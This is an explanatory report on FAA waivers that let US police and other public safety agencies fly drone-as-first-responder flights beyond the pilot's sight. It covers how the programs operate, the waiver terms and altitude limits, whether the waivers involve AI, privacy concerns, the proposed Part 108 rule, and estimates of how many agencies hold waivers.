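# Federal waivers for AI-navigated police drones in the United States

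## What the August 2026 reports said, and how police drones answer calls

In a drone as first responder (DFR) program, a police, fire or rescue agency sends a camera drone to an emergency call, usually from a rooftop and often before officers arrive. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, normally requires somebody on the ground to keep a drone in sight. An agency that wants to fly one across a city from a desk therefore has to ask the FAA to waive some of its rules, and agencies have been asking in large numbers since 2025. In *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*, published by the news site Truthout on August 10, 2026, Ludwig (2026) reported that hundreds of local police departments had received waivers "to fly surveillance drones that navigate with AI".

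The news was about three weeks old by then. Lipton (2026) had published a list of waiver holders on July 23 in *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had obtained the list from the FAA under the Freedom of Information Act. TechSpot's *First-responder drones are spreading rapidly across the US* (2026) followed a day later. Ludwig added interviews and local cases, and The Appeal, a criminal justice news site, co-published the article.

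Ludwig's sentence joins three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that "hundreds of police departments" have waivers depends on which agencies are on the list. EFF counted more than 1,000 public safety agencies with waivers as of February 2026, including fire departments and emergency managers. Ludwig wrote that the vast majority were law enforcement, which anyone can check by sorting the list.

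A waiver allows a police department to fly a drone out of its pilot's sight, but a department that holds one may not have started doing so. EFF noted that some departments on the list had not launched a program, though it took their applications as a sign of strong interest.

"Navigate with AI" is the least well supported of the three, because the list doesn't show it. Ludwig described the waivers as permission to operate autonomous drones. In the frequently asked questions on its *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025), the FAA instead describes relief from a rule about watching for other aircraft. The same waiver also covers flights that stay within the pilot's sight. The FAA calls DFR "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations", and adds that public safety agencies usually use the term for a "semi-autonomous" flight. Ludwig's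 claim about AI therefore depends on evidence about the drones that departments actually fly. The main source for it is Beryl Lipton, EFF's senior investigative researcher, who told Truthout that "the human increasingly is not flying the drone" and that a person is often still there to manage the video feed. "Increasingly" is fair, since some departments now leave most of the flying to software while others still do most of it by hand.

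### From the call to the landing

The sequence below mostly follows *Drone as First Responder*, a January 2026 guide for police from CJTTEC, a technology center funded by the National Institute of Justice.

When someone dials 911, the call appears in the department's dispatch software. In some departments, drone staff also listen live through Live911, a product that streams the call and the caller's location. In most programs, a person then decides whether to send a drone, weighing the weather, the type of call, the distance, and whether another call needs the aircraft more. In Brookhaven, Georgia, a communications operator runs through a mental checklist and, if a drone would help, asks a pilot to launch one.

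Aerodome, now part of Flock Safety (best known for its license plate cameras), developed software that can judge whether a 911 call merits a drone and launch the nearest one. A gunshot detector can also trigger a launch. But CJTTEC treats dispatch without human involvement as the next stage of DFR, not as ordinary practice. Charles Werner, director of the public safety drone nonprofit DRONERESPONDERS, likewise told the University of Virginia that automatic launch at the first 911 call was still in the future.

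In the newer programs, the drone waits in a dock, an unattended weatherproof box where it also lands and recharges. An operator at a desk types an address or drops a pin on a map, then the dock opens and software launches the drone. Brookhaven uses the older method, with a pilot on the roof at each of two launch sites, and its drones often reach the scene within 70 seconds. Miami Beach, Florida, is testing a system in which an officer, not a desk operator, triggers the launch by requesting backup at a traffic stop. The officer's body camera transmits its location, and a drone flies there without anyone steering it.

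Either software or a pilot steers the drone to the scene, and practice varies by department. Police in Redmond, Washington, fly mainly autonomously. Miami Beach police fly most missions by hand, because the city is compact and the pilots work closely with officers on the ground. The remote pilot in command is legally responsible for the flight even when software steers. EFF writes that automation lets one operator "fly" several drones at once. That is technically possible, but the FAA designed its fast-track waiver around one pilot and one drone, and it considers any other arrangement case by case.

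Once the drone is overhead, people handle most of the tasks. Its video streams to the officers on their way and to a control room, often a "real-time crime center" where analysts already watch other live feeds. Miami Beach assigns at least two people during the week and on special event weekends. A civilian flies the drone and studies the video, while a sworn officer talks to dispatchers and patrol officers over the radio.

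Drone video can change how officers approach a suspect. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023) describes a 2019 case in Chula Vista, California, in which a caller reported a man waving a handgun outside a taco shop. A drone arrived in under a minute and a half. The operator watched the man, described him to the officers, and then saw him light a cigarette with the "gun". The officers walked up without drawing their weapons and arrested him for possessing narcotics. The police picked this case because it went well, so it isn't evidence of how often calls turn out this way.

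When the call is over or the battery runs low, the operator recalls the drone or it flies back by itself. In a dock-based program, it lands in its dock without help. Staff then check the drone for damage, in person or through cameras on the dock. Redmond's police found that they could not swap the batteries of docked drones, which slowed their responses.

Finally, staff record the mission in the department's files, and the video can go into the same kind of evidence storage as body camera footage. Many departments also list their flights on a public web page called a transparency portal. King and colleagues found that by 2023, some departments recorded on the way out, some had stopped filming on the way home, and some let the operator decide when to record. Chula Vista's police began tilting the camera upward on the return flight after residents objected to it pointing down at them.

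### Drones from the trunk of a car

Police have long used drones that an officer carries in a patrol car and flies by hand at the scene, and many departments still do. This method suits searches for missing people, standoffs and crash-site mapping, where police have time. The drone cannot give officers information before they arrive, because it travels with them.

Matt Sloane of Skyfire, a consulting firm that has worked with more than 600 patrol programs, told King and colleagues that such programs sometimes fail because the department has too few drones and pilots to cover its territory, and those it has tend to be elsewhere when an emergency happens. A few drones on well-chosen roofs can do better than these patrols.

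Some departments have begun to combine the two practices. Redmond also releases drones from patrol cars and lets the control center fly them. Asheville, North Carolina, has mounted a dock on a pickup truck. Some departments and vendors call this DFR too, but CJTTEC reserves the term for drones that wait at fixed sites. This is one reason counts of DFR programs differ.

### Why the ordinary rules get in the way

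Most police drone pilots start under Part 107, the FAA's ordinary rules for drones under 55 pounds. The pilot must hold a certificate, and the pilot or a designated observer must be able to see the drone. Flying where neither can see it, called flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), requires special permission under Part 107.

This rule severely limits DFR programs. CJTTEC puts a drone's usual range at 1 to 1.5 miles from the launch site within line of sight, and at 3 miles or more with BVLOS permission. Extending the range to 3 miles increases the area one rooftop can cover from roughly 3–7 square miles to about 28. The rule also requires someone to be on the roof for every flight, whatever the weather. Police in Clovis, California, had no BVLOS waiver, and their roof could reach 110 degrees Fahrenheit in July and August. That was too hot for the pilot, and the drone kept overheating.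 The department put its program on hold because of the heat and a staff shortage.

A government agency can instead fly its drone as a "public aircraft" under Part 91, the general rules for aircraft. These include the see-and-avoid rule, 14 CFR 91.113(b), which requires pilots to watch for other aircraft and keep clear of them. A drone pilot is not in the aircraft and so, according to the FAA, cannot comply. The agencies on EFF's list hold Part 91 waivers, certificates that waive this rule and some others for public safety agencies, subject to conditions.

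In its review of the previous year, EFF (2025) wrote that all DFR programs need a waiver to fly out of sight. That is nearly right, but Clovis ran a program without one, and CJTTEC describes a basic version that keeps the drone in view. A department does need a waiver for an operator at a desk to send a drone to a call across town. It can also have a waiver without running a program.

### Chula Vista and the spread since

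Between 2017 and 2020 the FAA ran a pilot program in which local governments and companies tested new kinds of drone flight. The police of Chula Vista, a city of about 277,000 people near San Diego, used it to develop the DFR concept. They had met with community groups, local politicians and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) for a year before buying a drone, and started DFR flights in October 2018.

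The early model used little automation. A "teleoperator", an experienced first responder, sat indoors and controlled both the drone and its camera. The remote pilot in command stood on the roof with a second controller, ready to take over if, for example, a helicopter came in low. Observers watched the sky. A single flight could occupy three or more people, and much of the effect of docks and waivers since then has been to remove people from the roof.

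By August 2023 Chula Vista's drones had answered more than 15,000 calls, and King and colleagues counted at least 16 departments with active programs and about 100 others exploring the idea. Two former captains who helped originate the Chula Vista program had also gone to work for drone makers, Fritz Reber for Skydio and Don Redmond for its competitor BRINC. Both are often quoted on the merits of DFR, so their employers are relevant.

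The number of programs after 2023 is uncertain. CJTTEC puts it at "several dozen", a figure taken from a June 2024 EFF article, but acknowledges that the exact number is unknown. In Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*, published after the FAA eased its process in 2025, Flock Safety alone reported DFR contracts with 85 police departments. The article also names New York, Los Angeles, Dallas and Denver among the cities that had started or announced programs. Werner once predicted that the field would grow from 40 agencies to 400 within a year, and DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, judged that EFF's list had exceeded that forecast. But the list counts agencies that are allowed to run DFR programs, and Werner was predicting how many would actually run them.

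Many more agencies own a drone of some kind. Gettinger's *Public Safety Drones* (2018) found that at least 910 state and local police, fire and emergency agencies had acquired one by May 2018, a few months before Chula Vista began. By late 2024, 1,500 police and sheriff's departments were flying drones, up 150 percent since 2018, according to Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones*. The latest count, which CJTTEC took from EFF's Atlas of Surveillance, a database of police technology, is about 1,700 agencies. That is a little under one in ten of the country's nearly 18,000 police agencies.

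The true number is probably higher, since the Atlas covers only the agencies that EFF knows about. DRONERESPONDERS already put the number of police departments with drones above 3,000 in 2023. Skydio announced in December 2025 that more than 1,000 public safety agencies had its aircraft (McNabb, 2025, *Skydio Reaches Deployment in More Than 1,000 Public Safety Agencies*). Its Chinese rival DJI was still the leading supplier to these agencies at the time.

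### What police hope for and what critics fear

The police case for drones starts from a shortage of officers. Between 2019 and 2023, the average response time rose from 51 to 146 minutes in New Orleans and from 18 to 33 minutes in New York City. CJTTEC attributes the increases largely to falling staff numbers. A drone flies straight over traffic, and police hope it will show officers what to expect, keep a suspect in view, and sometimes make the officers' trip unnecessary. Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders* gives the example of a reported disturbance that has ended by the time the drone arrives.

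Civil liberties groups object to the same aerial view because a drone can film backyards, roofs and rooms behind windows from too far away for people to notice, and software can later search the footage for license plates. Privacy advocates also worry that people will stay away from protests if they expect a police camera overhead, inewsource (2026) reported from San Diego County. Lipton told The Appeal that "first responder" is a more palatable name for "plain old surveillance".

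The ACLU accepted that sending a drone to a 911 call differs from mass surveillance, but it feared that police departments would go on to use drones for more than such calls. In 2023, most programs used their drones only for emergency calls and other requests for help, but police in Beverly Hills had begun sending their drone on patrol, with the community's approval.

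## What the federal waiver permits and forbids

Regulators wrote the see-and-avoid rule for pilots who can look out of a cockpit. In a June 2026 notice, the FAA cited it as the main example of a rule that drones cannot follow.

A police department that flies under Part 91 needs relief even for flights its officers can watch from start to finish, because the pilot is still not in the aircraft. The FAA put flights within and beyond the pilot's sight into one certificate, so a department can hold the waiver and use it only for drones that an officer flies by hand and keeps in view.

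The waiver leaves the duty to avoid collisions in place. A drone must still give way to all crewed aircraft, and the FAA still applies rule 91.111, which forbids creating a hazard to them. The waiver changes how a department may meet that duty. The department can keep the drone low, where crewed aircraft rarely fly, or use equipment that detects other aircraft.

The FAA posts the certificates it issues in a public register. Two show how the waiver works and how it has changed. The FAA issued the *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025) to the police of Chula Vista in June of that year, and the *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) to the police of Toledo, Ohio, a year later. Both waive the see-and-avoid rule and several others that a low-flying drone would immediately break. One of these normally requires aircraft over a city to stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest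 nearby obstacle. Others require radio contact with air traffic control, or its clearance, near certain airports.

### Who qualifies, and how they apply

An applicant must meet two legal requirements. First, it must be a public aircraft operator. A city or county qualifies if it owns its drones, or leases them exclusively for at least 90 days in a row, and does not fly them commercially. Second, it must be a public safety organization, meaning its main work is keeping the public safe and well. An ordinary police department meets both requirements. A volunteer fire company usually fails the first because it is not part of a government. According to Skydio's *Obtain a Public Safety Part 91 BVLOS Waiver* (2026), the drone maker's guide for customers, the FAA now has a similar waiver for government bodies that fail only the second.

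Departments have applied by email since April 2025. A department chooses one of two versions of the waiver and asks the FAA for the packet, which contains a checklist, a blank application form and a sample letter. One official, the "responsible person", initials the terms on the checklist and signs a letter stating that the department meets both tests. The department also describes its planned flights. Werner, of DRONERESPONDERS, wrote in Police1's *Navigating the latest FAA drone regulation updates for public safety* (2025) that the email is the entire submission and that a paragraph or two is enough for the description, which does not have to name the launch sites.

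The FAA can approve waivers quickly because it worked out the hazards and remedies in advance, so applicants accept a standard set of conditions instead of building their own safety case. Werner estimated in April 2025 that approval would take several weeks instead of ten months, and by September 2026 Skydio put the wait at about one week. Neither is neutral, because Werner's organization runs a working group that helped shape the process, and Skydio sells drones to the departments that use it. But both describe shorter waits, and the number of waivers issued since then is consistent with that.

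### The approvals it replaced

Before April 2025, the FAA's flight standards and air traffic branches both had to review a department's application. The resulting approvals were often narrow. "Jurisdictional" approvals covered flights within the pilot's sight. "First Responder BVLOS" approvals let the drone leave the pilot's sight, but only while an observer scanned the airspace around it.

A third kind, Tactical BVLOS, required no observer in emergencies. Chula Vista's police received this permission in 2020 for missions such as urban search and rescue, provided the drone stayed no more than 50 feet above nearby obstacles, NBC San Diego reported. Autonomy Global's *Three New Things From the FAA to Support Public Safety Drone Operations* adds that the drone could fly no farther than 1,500 feet from the pilot, and only in extreme emergencies. An officer could use the drone to look behind a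 building during a standoff, but not to answer a call across town.

The FAA loosened these limits through a few individual approvals in late 2024. In September it allowed New York City's police to fly citywide without observers, relying on low altitude and a receiver for ADS-B, the radio signal by which many aircraft broadcast their position. Skydio's *FAA Part 91 BVLOS Waiver Overhaul* dates the present system to that decision. In October, police in Campbell, California, received an experimental waiver for flights that relied on radar and optical sensors as well as ADS-B. In December, police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, received the first waiver under Part 107, the ordinary drone rules, to allow DFR flights without an observer. It covered flights outside controlled airspace, up to 200 feet above the ground or above the highest obstacle.

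The standard waiver's two versions resemble the New York and Campbell approvals. Departments that hold one of the older Part 91 approvals may keep using it until it expires, but the FAA will not renew it. Neighboring departments may therefore fly under quite different conditions for some years.

Groups that cannot fly public aircraft can apply for a nearly equivalent waiver under Part 107. The FAA's guide to this waiver (2025) names volunteer fire departments and some ambulance services as likely users. The drone must stay within a mile of the pilot and close to obstacles, and a drone heavier than 0.88 pounds needs a parachute. Flights in controlled airspace require a separate authorization. The first item on the FAA's *Part 107 PSO-SO Checklist* requires applicants to confirm that they are not asking to run a DFR program or to fly from a dock. A police department that wants DFR flights under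 Part 107 has to submit a different application, as Fort Wayne did.

### How high the drone may fly

About 87 percent of applicants ask for the shielded version of the Part 91 waiver, in which the drone stays low or close to obstacles. The other 13 percent or so can ask to fly up to 400 feet because they have detect-and-avoid equipment, such as radar, cameras or microphones, that can find aircraft not broadcasting ADS-B. The FAA's *Public Safety Toolkit*, a web page for police and fire agencies, tells departments without such equipment that the 200-foot shielded waiver "is for you".

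Under the shielded limit, a drone beyond its pilot's sight may always fly up to 200 feet above the ground in uncontrolled airspace, where air traffic controllers do not direct flights. Within 100 feet of an obstacle, it may also fly up to 100 feet above the obstacle's top, but never higher than 400 feet above the ground.

Within 100 feet of a 150-foot apartment building, the drone may climb to 250 feet, which is 100 feet above the building. Adding 100 feet to the height of a 350-foot tower gives 450 feet, so the 400-foot cap applies there. When the drone leaves the tower for the next street, it has to come down to 200 feet by the time it is more than 100 feet away. Buildings lower than 100 feet don't raise the limit, so over a suburb of two-story houses it is 200 feet almost everywhere.

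The FAA's facility maps divide the controlled airspace near many airports into squares, each with a maximum height for drones. In these squares, the shielded limit is 200 feet or the height on the map, whichever is lower, even near tall buildings. Some squares show zero, and the waiver alone does not let a drone fly in them.

| Where the drone is | Shielded limit | Limit with detect-and-avoid equipment |
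|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled airspace, no tall obstacle nearby | 200 feet | 400 feet |
| Uncontrolled airspace, within 100 feet of a 150-foot building | 250 feet | 400 feet |
| Uncontrolled airspace, within 100 feet of a 350-foot building | 400 feet | 400 feet |
| Controlled airspace, map height 300 feet | 200 feet | 300 feet |
| Controlled airspace, map height 100 feet | 100 feet | 100 feet |
| Controlled airspace, map height zero | No flight | No flight |

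*Limits for flights beyond the pilot's sight, worked out from the FAA's July 2025 rules for shielded flights and the 2026 Toledo certificate.*

The higher limits in the last column apply only where the equipment can detect aircraft. Outside that area, Toledo's drones must follow the same shielded limits as everyone else's.

Older certificates can be stricter. Chula Vista's, from June 2025, allows a drone above 200 feet only within 50 feet of an obstacle. Over the 150-foot apartment building, the limit is therefore 200 feet, the same as over open ground. Less than a month later, the FAA was describing the 100-foot allowance to new applicants. Toledo's certificate keeps the 50-foot distance only for the programmed route home, which must stay below 200 feet or within 50 feet of an obstacle.

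A department near an airport can ask for broader permissions. Chula Vista is close to two airfields, Brown Field and a naval landing field at Imperial Beach, and the map limits there hindered its program. In February 2026 the police received a second document, the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver or Authorization* (2026), which lets them fly up to 200 feet inside marked areas around both airfields without contacting the control tower. It lasts two years. The police must publish a notice to other pilots at least a day before routine flights. In an emergency they can publish it just before takeoff, or skip it if issuing it might endanger people on the ground. If a single emergency requires a flight beyond its permissions, any department can ask an FAA operations center for special approval.

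The waiver sets no maximum distance for shielded flights, but batteries and radio coverage limit it in practice. For drones with detect-and-avoid equipment, the detection range usually determines how far they can fly at the higher altitude.

#### How well low flight protects other aircraft

The argument for shielding is that an airplane or helicopter has little reason to be 50 feet from a wall or 150 feet above a street. That is plausible for most of a city, and it explains why the FAA doesn't require radar at these heights. Police in Dearborn, Michigan, for example, may fly without observers using only the drone's built-in ADS-B receiver, according to Skydio's *Part 91 Certificate of Waiver*.

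But some helicopters do fly low, and an ADS-B receiver cannot detect one that isn't transmitting. In its training slides, Skydio warns customers with the example of Elgin, Illinois, where all the airspace is uncontrolled and the FAA's map shows no restrictions, yet two hospitals have helipads. Skydio suggests that police ask the hospitals about their usual flight paths and program the drone to keep away from the pads. The FAA's terms leave these precautions to the department. Before each flight, the pilot should go through a checklist of hazards within a mile of the route, including helipads. The checklist is optional in an urgent emergency, so the pilot may well skip it when sending a drone to a serious 911 call.

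### The other conditions

The waiver lasts 48 months, and the FAA can cancel it at any time. Breaking any of its terms is grounds for cancellation.

A department may fly day and night, but the drone must have a flashing anti-collision light visible for three miles. The FAA forbids "lights out" flights, even by day, because they endanger crewed aircraft. A pilot may dim the light for safety, but not to keep a suspect from noticing the drone.

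The weather limits have loosened. In July 2025 the FAA required three miles of visibility and made drones stay 500 feet below clouds and 2,000 feet to the side of them. Toledo's police need only one mile of visibility and have to keep their drones out of the clouds. This may matter as much as the altitude limits for a program meant to answer emergency calls whenever they come in.

Whether a drone may fly over people depends on the model and the purpose of the flight. A department can use a model that meets the FAA's safety standards for such flights. Otherwise, a drone heavier than 0.88 pounds needs a parachute and protection against its propellers cutting someone. The exception is a flight to save a life, and then only for as long as necessary. The FAA warns departments not to apply this exception too broadly, since "every call out is not a life-safety emergency", and flights over outdoor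 crowds usually aren't either. It advises departments that plan to send a drone to every call to buy a compliant model or a parachute. These conditions address the risk of a drone falling on someone. The FAA sets no condition on filming the crowd.

The drone must also carry Remote ID, which broadcasts its identity and position, and an ADS-B receiver that picks up both frequencies aircraft use. A flight-tracking website does not count as a receiver. The drone must weigh less than 55 pounds and fly no faster than 100 miles per hour. An observer is optional.

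Pilots need no FAA certificate under this waiver. Because the flights are public aircraft operations, the department certifies its own pilots and the airworthiness of its drones, and it also sets the training. Skydio notes that many agencies start with the FAA's Part 107 certificate and add their own training, but a department may choose a different approach. By contrast, a private operator must pass the FAA's test before flying for pay.

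Departments don't send the FAA routine reports, but they must report accidents, any loss of control, and any time the drone comes within 500 feet of a crewed aircraft. They must also keep lists of their pilots and drones and a record of flight times, which the FAA can ask to see. Nobody has to tell the FAA why a drone took off, where it went or what it recorded. As a result, the FAA doesn't routinely learn how much departments use their waivers, or whether they use them at all.

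### Whether the waiver covers AI

None of the 37 special provisions in Chula Vista's certificate or the 38 in Toledo's mentions AI, although Ludwig describes them as waivers "to fly surveillance drones that navigate with AI". The provisions don't require software to steer the drone, or make approval depend on a test of any software that does. The only automatic flight they require is a return home, programmed before takeoff, if the drone loses its control signal, which hobby drones have been able to do for years.

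The same certificate covers flights with very different amounts of automation. Skydio's *Obtain a Public Safety Part 91 BVLOS Certificate of Waiver* (2025) lists three ways to fly the company's X10 drone under the certificate. The pilot can stand beside the drone with a handheld controller, an officer on patrol can set the drone down in the street for a distant pilot to take over, or the drone can sit in a dock. The certificate does not show which of these a department has chosen.

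The waiver requires a human pilot for each flight, but the pilot can meet this requirement by watching software fly the drone. One person may command only one drone at a time unless the FAA authorizes more. The FAA had done so for 12 agencies by March 2026, according to DroneXL (2026).

The FAA comes closest to addressing AI in *Detect and Avoid Equipment and Systems* (2025), a form for applicants with such equipment. The FAA asks whether the drone avoids other aircraft automatically or needs the pilot to act. If the maneuver is automatic, it also asks whether the pilot can watch it and take over, and what happens if the system fails. The form has space for test results, including false alarms, and a question about detection range "with any classifier in place". A classifier is software that sorts what the sensors pick up, and it often uses machine learning.

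The FAA does look at some software that may be AI, but filling out the form is voluntary, both automatic and manual avoidance are acceptable, and only about 13 percent of applicants have the equipment. The questions cover avoiding aircraft and obstacles, not whether software can pick out a suspect, follow a car or decide which 911 calls should get a drone. Toledo's police may not change an FAA-approved system without an amendment to their waiver, and somebody must watch the system during flight.

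#### EFF's reading

EFF describes the waivers as "needed to automate drone operations" and sees the rush for them as a shift from "human-operated aerial surveillance to AI-based autonomous drone use".

A dock is of little use if a person must stand outside and keep the drone in view. The waiver removes the need for that person, which makes it worthwhile for a department to buy drones that launch and steer themselves. The FAA clearly expects some departments to do so, since its detect-and-avoid form includes a question about the radio link to the dock, "if used".

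Part 107 requires a pilot who is able to direct the drone, but the pilot does not have to steer it by hand. Automated flights within sight were already legal before the FAA relaxed the requirement that someone watch the drone or the sky around it. EFF writes that FAA rules used to require a human to fly police drones to the scene manually, but the documents do not support that claim.

Some departments on the list may want only flights within sight, though EFF treats every department on it as strongly interested in DFR. Since April 2025, the FAA has not offered new applicants the older Part 91 approvals for such flights, so a department that wants only those now applies for the same certificate as one that plans a network of docks. The list alone doesn't show how many departments did so.

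### Privacy and the purpose of flights

Neither certificate addresses privacy. The FAA does not limit what the camera may record, how long police may keep the video or who may see it, and it does not require a warrant. Its conditions are meant to protect other aircraft and people under the drone. In the shielded version, the rule that keeps drones away from helicopters has the side effect of keeping their cameras close to homes.

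Unlike Tactical BVLOS, the waiver does not limit police to emergencies. Flights must match what the department declared in its application, so a narrow declaration could restrict them. But Skydio offers its customers a model email that asks for permission to conduct "law enforcement and emergency response operations" across a whole city, which is broad enough to allow patrols. The federal waiver therefore does little to address the ACLU's fear that departments would move beyond 911 calls.

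State and local law can restrict police drone flights that the FAA has approved. Each certificate carries a note that it "does not constitute a waiver of any State law or local ordinance". If a state requires a warrant for some kinds of drone surveillance, or a city council forbids flights over protests, the FAA waiver does not exempt the police from those rules.

### Part 108, the rule that may come next

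The waiver exempts police drones from rules written for other aircraft. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, that would make flight beyond visual line of sight routine. According to Autonomy Global's (2025) summary of the 700-plus-page proposal, flights would generally stay below 400 feet, and a framework would allow outside companies to help manage drone traffic. The FAA would rely less on detailed prescriptions and more on performance standards, which operators and manufacturers could meet in different ways.

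The proposal deals with automation much more directly than the waivers do. Instead of a pilot, a "flight coordinator" would oversee a largely automated drone and step in when necessary. The proposal would also give drones the right of way in some places over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, which would change the old duty to see and avoid. Safety is the main point of contention, Daleo (2026) reported for pilots in June in *The Great Drone Debate*. The FAA received more than 3,000 comments in the first round and another 800 after it reopened the comment period, many of them from public safety agencies, according to Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*.

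The rule appeals to police because it would be permanent. An FAA official told the same outlet in March 2026 that the agency wanted to replace ad hoc relief with "clear, scalable regulatory pathways". In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Badgi (2026) names emergency response among the fields that the rule could transform if the FAA gets the safety design right. Police depend on it less than delivery companies do, however, because they can already get a four-year waiver in about a week. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *BVLOS Rule Will Be Starting Point, Not Finish Line* expect the rule to be only a first step even for commercial operators.

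In July 2026, the final version of the FAA's Part 108 rule went to the White House office that reviews federal regulations. *The FAA Has Seven Days Left on Its Drone Rule* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter, reports that the rule had been there for 143 days by November 30 and gives Congress's deadline as December 7. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on December 3 that the review was still under way. As of December 5, a police department still needs a waiver to fly a drone beyond anyone's sight.

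## How many agencies hold waivers, and who they are

The FAA has probably issued about 2,300 Part 91 waivers, to roughly 2,000 agencies, since it opened the fast-track process in April 2025. Both totals are unofficial estimates based on two public records, which cover different periods, and a figure the FAA published in between.

EFF's list names more than 1,000 agencies that received waivers between April 2025 and February 2026. According to DroneXL, the list gives approval and expiration dates for each agency. EFF also put the agencies on a map, where residents can look for their own police department. The list was five months old when EFF published it in July.

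The FAA keeps adding to its online register, which had 952 entries on August 21, 2026, and 1,600 on November 30. Each row gives the holder's name, its city and state, the waiver number and a link to the certificate. Anyone sorting the entries by state has to check them, because the register contains a few clerical errors, such as placing Northern Arizona University's police in Arkansas.

### Growth since 2018

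An FAA representative told EFF that the agency had granted 976 DFR waivers between 2018, when the first program began, and April 2025. Police1 reports just over 50 between 2018 and 2024. The few extra months cannot explain the gap. The FAA's figure probably includes older, narrower approvals, while Police1 seems to count only waivers for full DFR programs. The smaller number fits better with other counts from those years. King and colleagues found at least 16 active programs in 2023, and Werner's forecast of 400 agencies started from a base of 40.

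The size of the increase depends on which earlier waivers are counted. EFF wrote that the FAA issued more waivers in ten months than in the previous seven years combined, which is true by a small margin if the earlier total is 976. If only about 50 of those earlier waivers allowed anything like a modern DFR program, the number of agencies with that permission grew about twentyfold.

The FAA received the first applications under the new process on April 15, 2025, and several agencies had their waivers within two or three days. EFF reported 410 approvals in the first two months. The FAA's *Drone Debrief* puts the total after eight months at more than 950. That total includes waivers under Part 107, but probably few of them, since the FAA had issued only 34 Part 107 public safety waivers by January 2025, according to DroneXL (2025).

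| Period or date | Total | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2024 | Just over 50 | DFR waivers, according to Police1 |
| 2018 to April 2025 | 976 | DFR waivers, according to an FAA representative |
| First two months of the new process | 410 | Waivers under the new process |
| First eight months of the new process | More than 950 | Part 91 and Part 107 waivers together |
| April 2025 to February 2026 | More than 1,000 | Agencies on EFF's list |
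| By March 2026 | More than 1,100 | Waivers, according to DroneXL |
| August 21, 2026 | 952 | Entries in the FAA register |
| September 10, 2026 | 1,071 | Entries in the FAA register |
| October 1, 2026 | 1,200 | Entries in the FAA register |
| November 30, 2026 | 1,600 | Entries in the FAA register |

DroneXL also gives a total of more than 400 for September 2025, but that figure was probably out of date. The FAA issued 410 approvals in the first two months, so a total of just over 400 in September would mean it had almost stopped issuing waivers over the summer.

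### Why the register was shorter than EFF's list

In August 2026 the register had fewer entries than EFF's list had agencies in February, probably because it left out nearly all waivers from 2025, which make up most of EFF's list. The FAA starts a new number series each year, and the register runs roughly from the newest waiver to the oldest. On September 10, rows 1,001 to 1,025 held waivers numbered between 48 and 81 in the 2026 series. Only 46 rows came after them, about enough for numbers 1 to 47, so there was almost no room for waivers from 2025.

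By November 30, the FAA seems to have begun adding the missing waivers. The highest number among the newest entries was 1,435, so the 2026 series could not fill all 1,600 rows. Most of the other 165 or so rows are probably waivers from 2025, though some could be duplicates.

The register's jump from 1,200 to 1,600 entries makes recent growth look faster than it was. The FAA listed Georgia's emergency management agency in row 302 on October 1 and in row 551 on November 30, so 249 entries had appeared above it. The rest of the 400 additions, about 150, were further down, among the older waivers. New waivers appeared at about four a day in October and November, compared with about six a day in late August and September.

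The estimate of 2,300 waivers comes from adding the counts for the two years and subtracting some Part 107 waivers. The FAA issued more than 950 waivers in the first eight months of the process and had reached number 1,435 in the 2026 series by the end of November, for a total of nearly 2,400 before the subtraction. The calculation assumes that the FAA issued a waiver for almost every number. The newest entries support this, since 27 of the 29 numbers from 1,407 to 1,435 appear in the register.

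#### Entries, waivers and agencies

There are fewer agencies than waivers because some agencies hold several. Police in Rialto, California, have received three in 2026. The FAA lists the police of Boulder, Colorado, twice on one page, and does the same for Kyle, Texas. Boston's fire department was on EFF's list by February 2026 and received another waiver in the fall, long before the first could have expired. The register doesn't include reasons for the repeats. A department might have bought detect-and-avoid equipment and moved up to the 400-foot version of the waiver, or corrected a mistake in its application.

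A waiver can cover just part of a large agency. For example, the FAA issued one to the Rancho Cucamonga station of the San Bernardino County sheriff's department. Other waivers cover more than one department, such as the one Tucson's police and firefighters share.

A press count from summer 2026 covered 551 register entries, for 535 waivers and 506 agencies. That is well below the 952 entries of August 21, so the count must either date from earlier in the summer or cover only part of the register. At its ratio of 92 agencies per 100 entries, 2,300 waivers would mean about 2,100 agencies. Some agencies, like Boston's fire department, hold waivers from both years, so 2,000 is a better guess, though it could easily be off by a couple of hundred.

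### Police departments, sheriffs and everyone else

The table below sorts 350 of the register's 1,600 entries by type. These 350 come from 14 pages spread across the newest 1,000 rows.

| Type of holder | Entries | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, town and county police | 202 | 58% | Los Angeles; Bryn Athyn, Pennsylvania |
| Sheriffs | 55 | 16% | Los Angeles County; Wallowa County, Oregon |
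| Fire departments | 25 | 7% | Boston; Aspen, Colorado |
| State, campus, school and transit police | 22 | 6% | Maryland State Police; Dallas school district |
| Joint police and fire | 11 | 3% | Tucson, Arizona |
| Other | 35 | 10% | Pennsylvania's prison system; US Coast Guard |

*Entries in the FAA register as of November 30, 2026.*

This sample is not random, and it leaves out the oldest 600 rows. But local police made up nearly the same share, 43 out of 75, on three pages of older waivers from the August and September versions of the register.

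Ludwig's phrase "hundreds of local police departments" is right. The 350 entries, which are less than a quarter of the register, include about 195 different local police departments. If the rest of the register is similar, local police account for about 900 entries. The same share of EFF's list, which Ludwig was describing, would be nearly 600 departments, so the phrase was right for that list too. Local police, sheriffs, and state, campus, school and transit police together make up 80 percent of the entries, which supports Ludwig's description of the holders as overwhelmingly law enforcement.

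The departments vary widely in size. The FAA has issued waivers to the police of Los Angeles, New Orleans, Fort Worth and San Diego, and to the marshal's office of New Berlin, a small town in Texas. DroneXL found the police departments of Indianapolis and Seward, Alaska, on EFF's list. A small department can get a waiver with little more than an email, so its presence on either record is weaker evidence of its plans than a budget vote or a signed contract would be.

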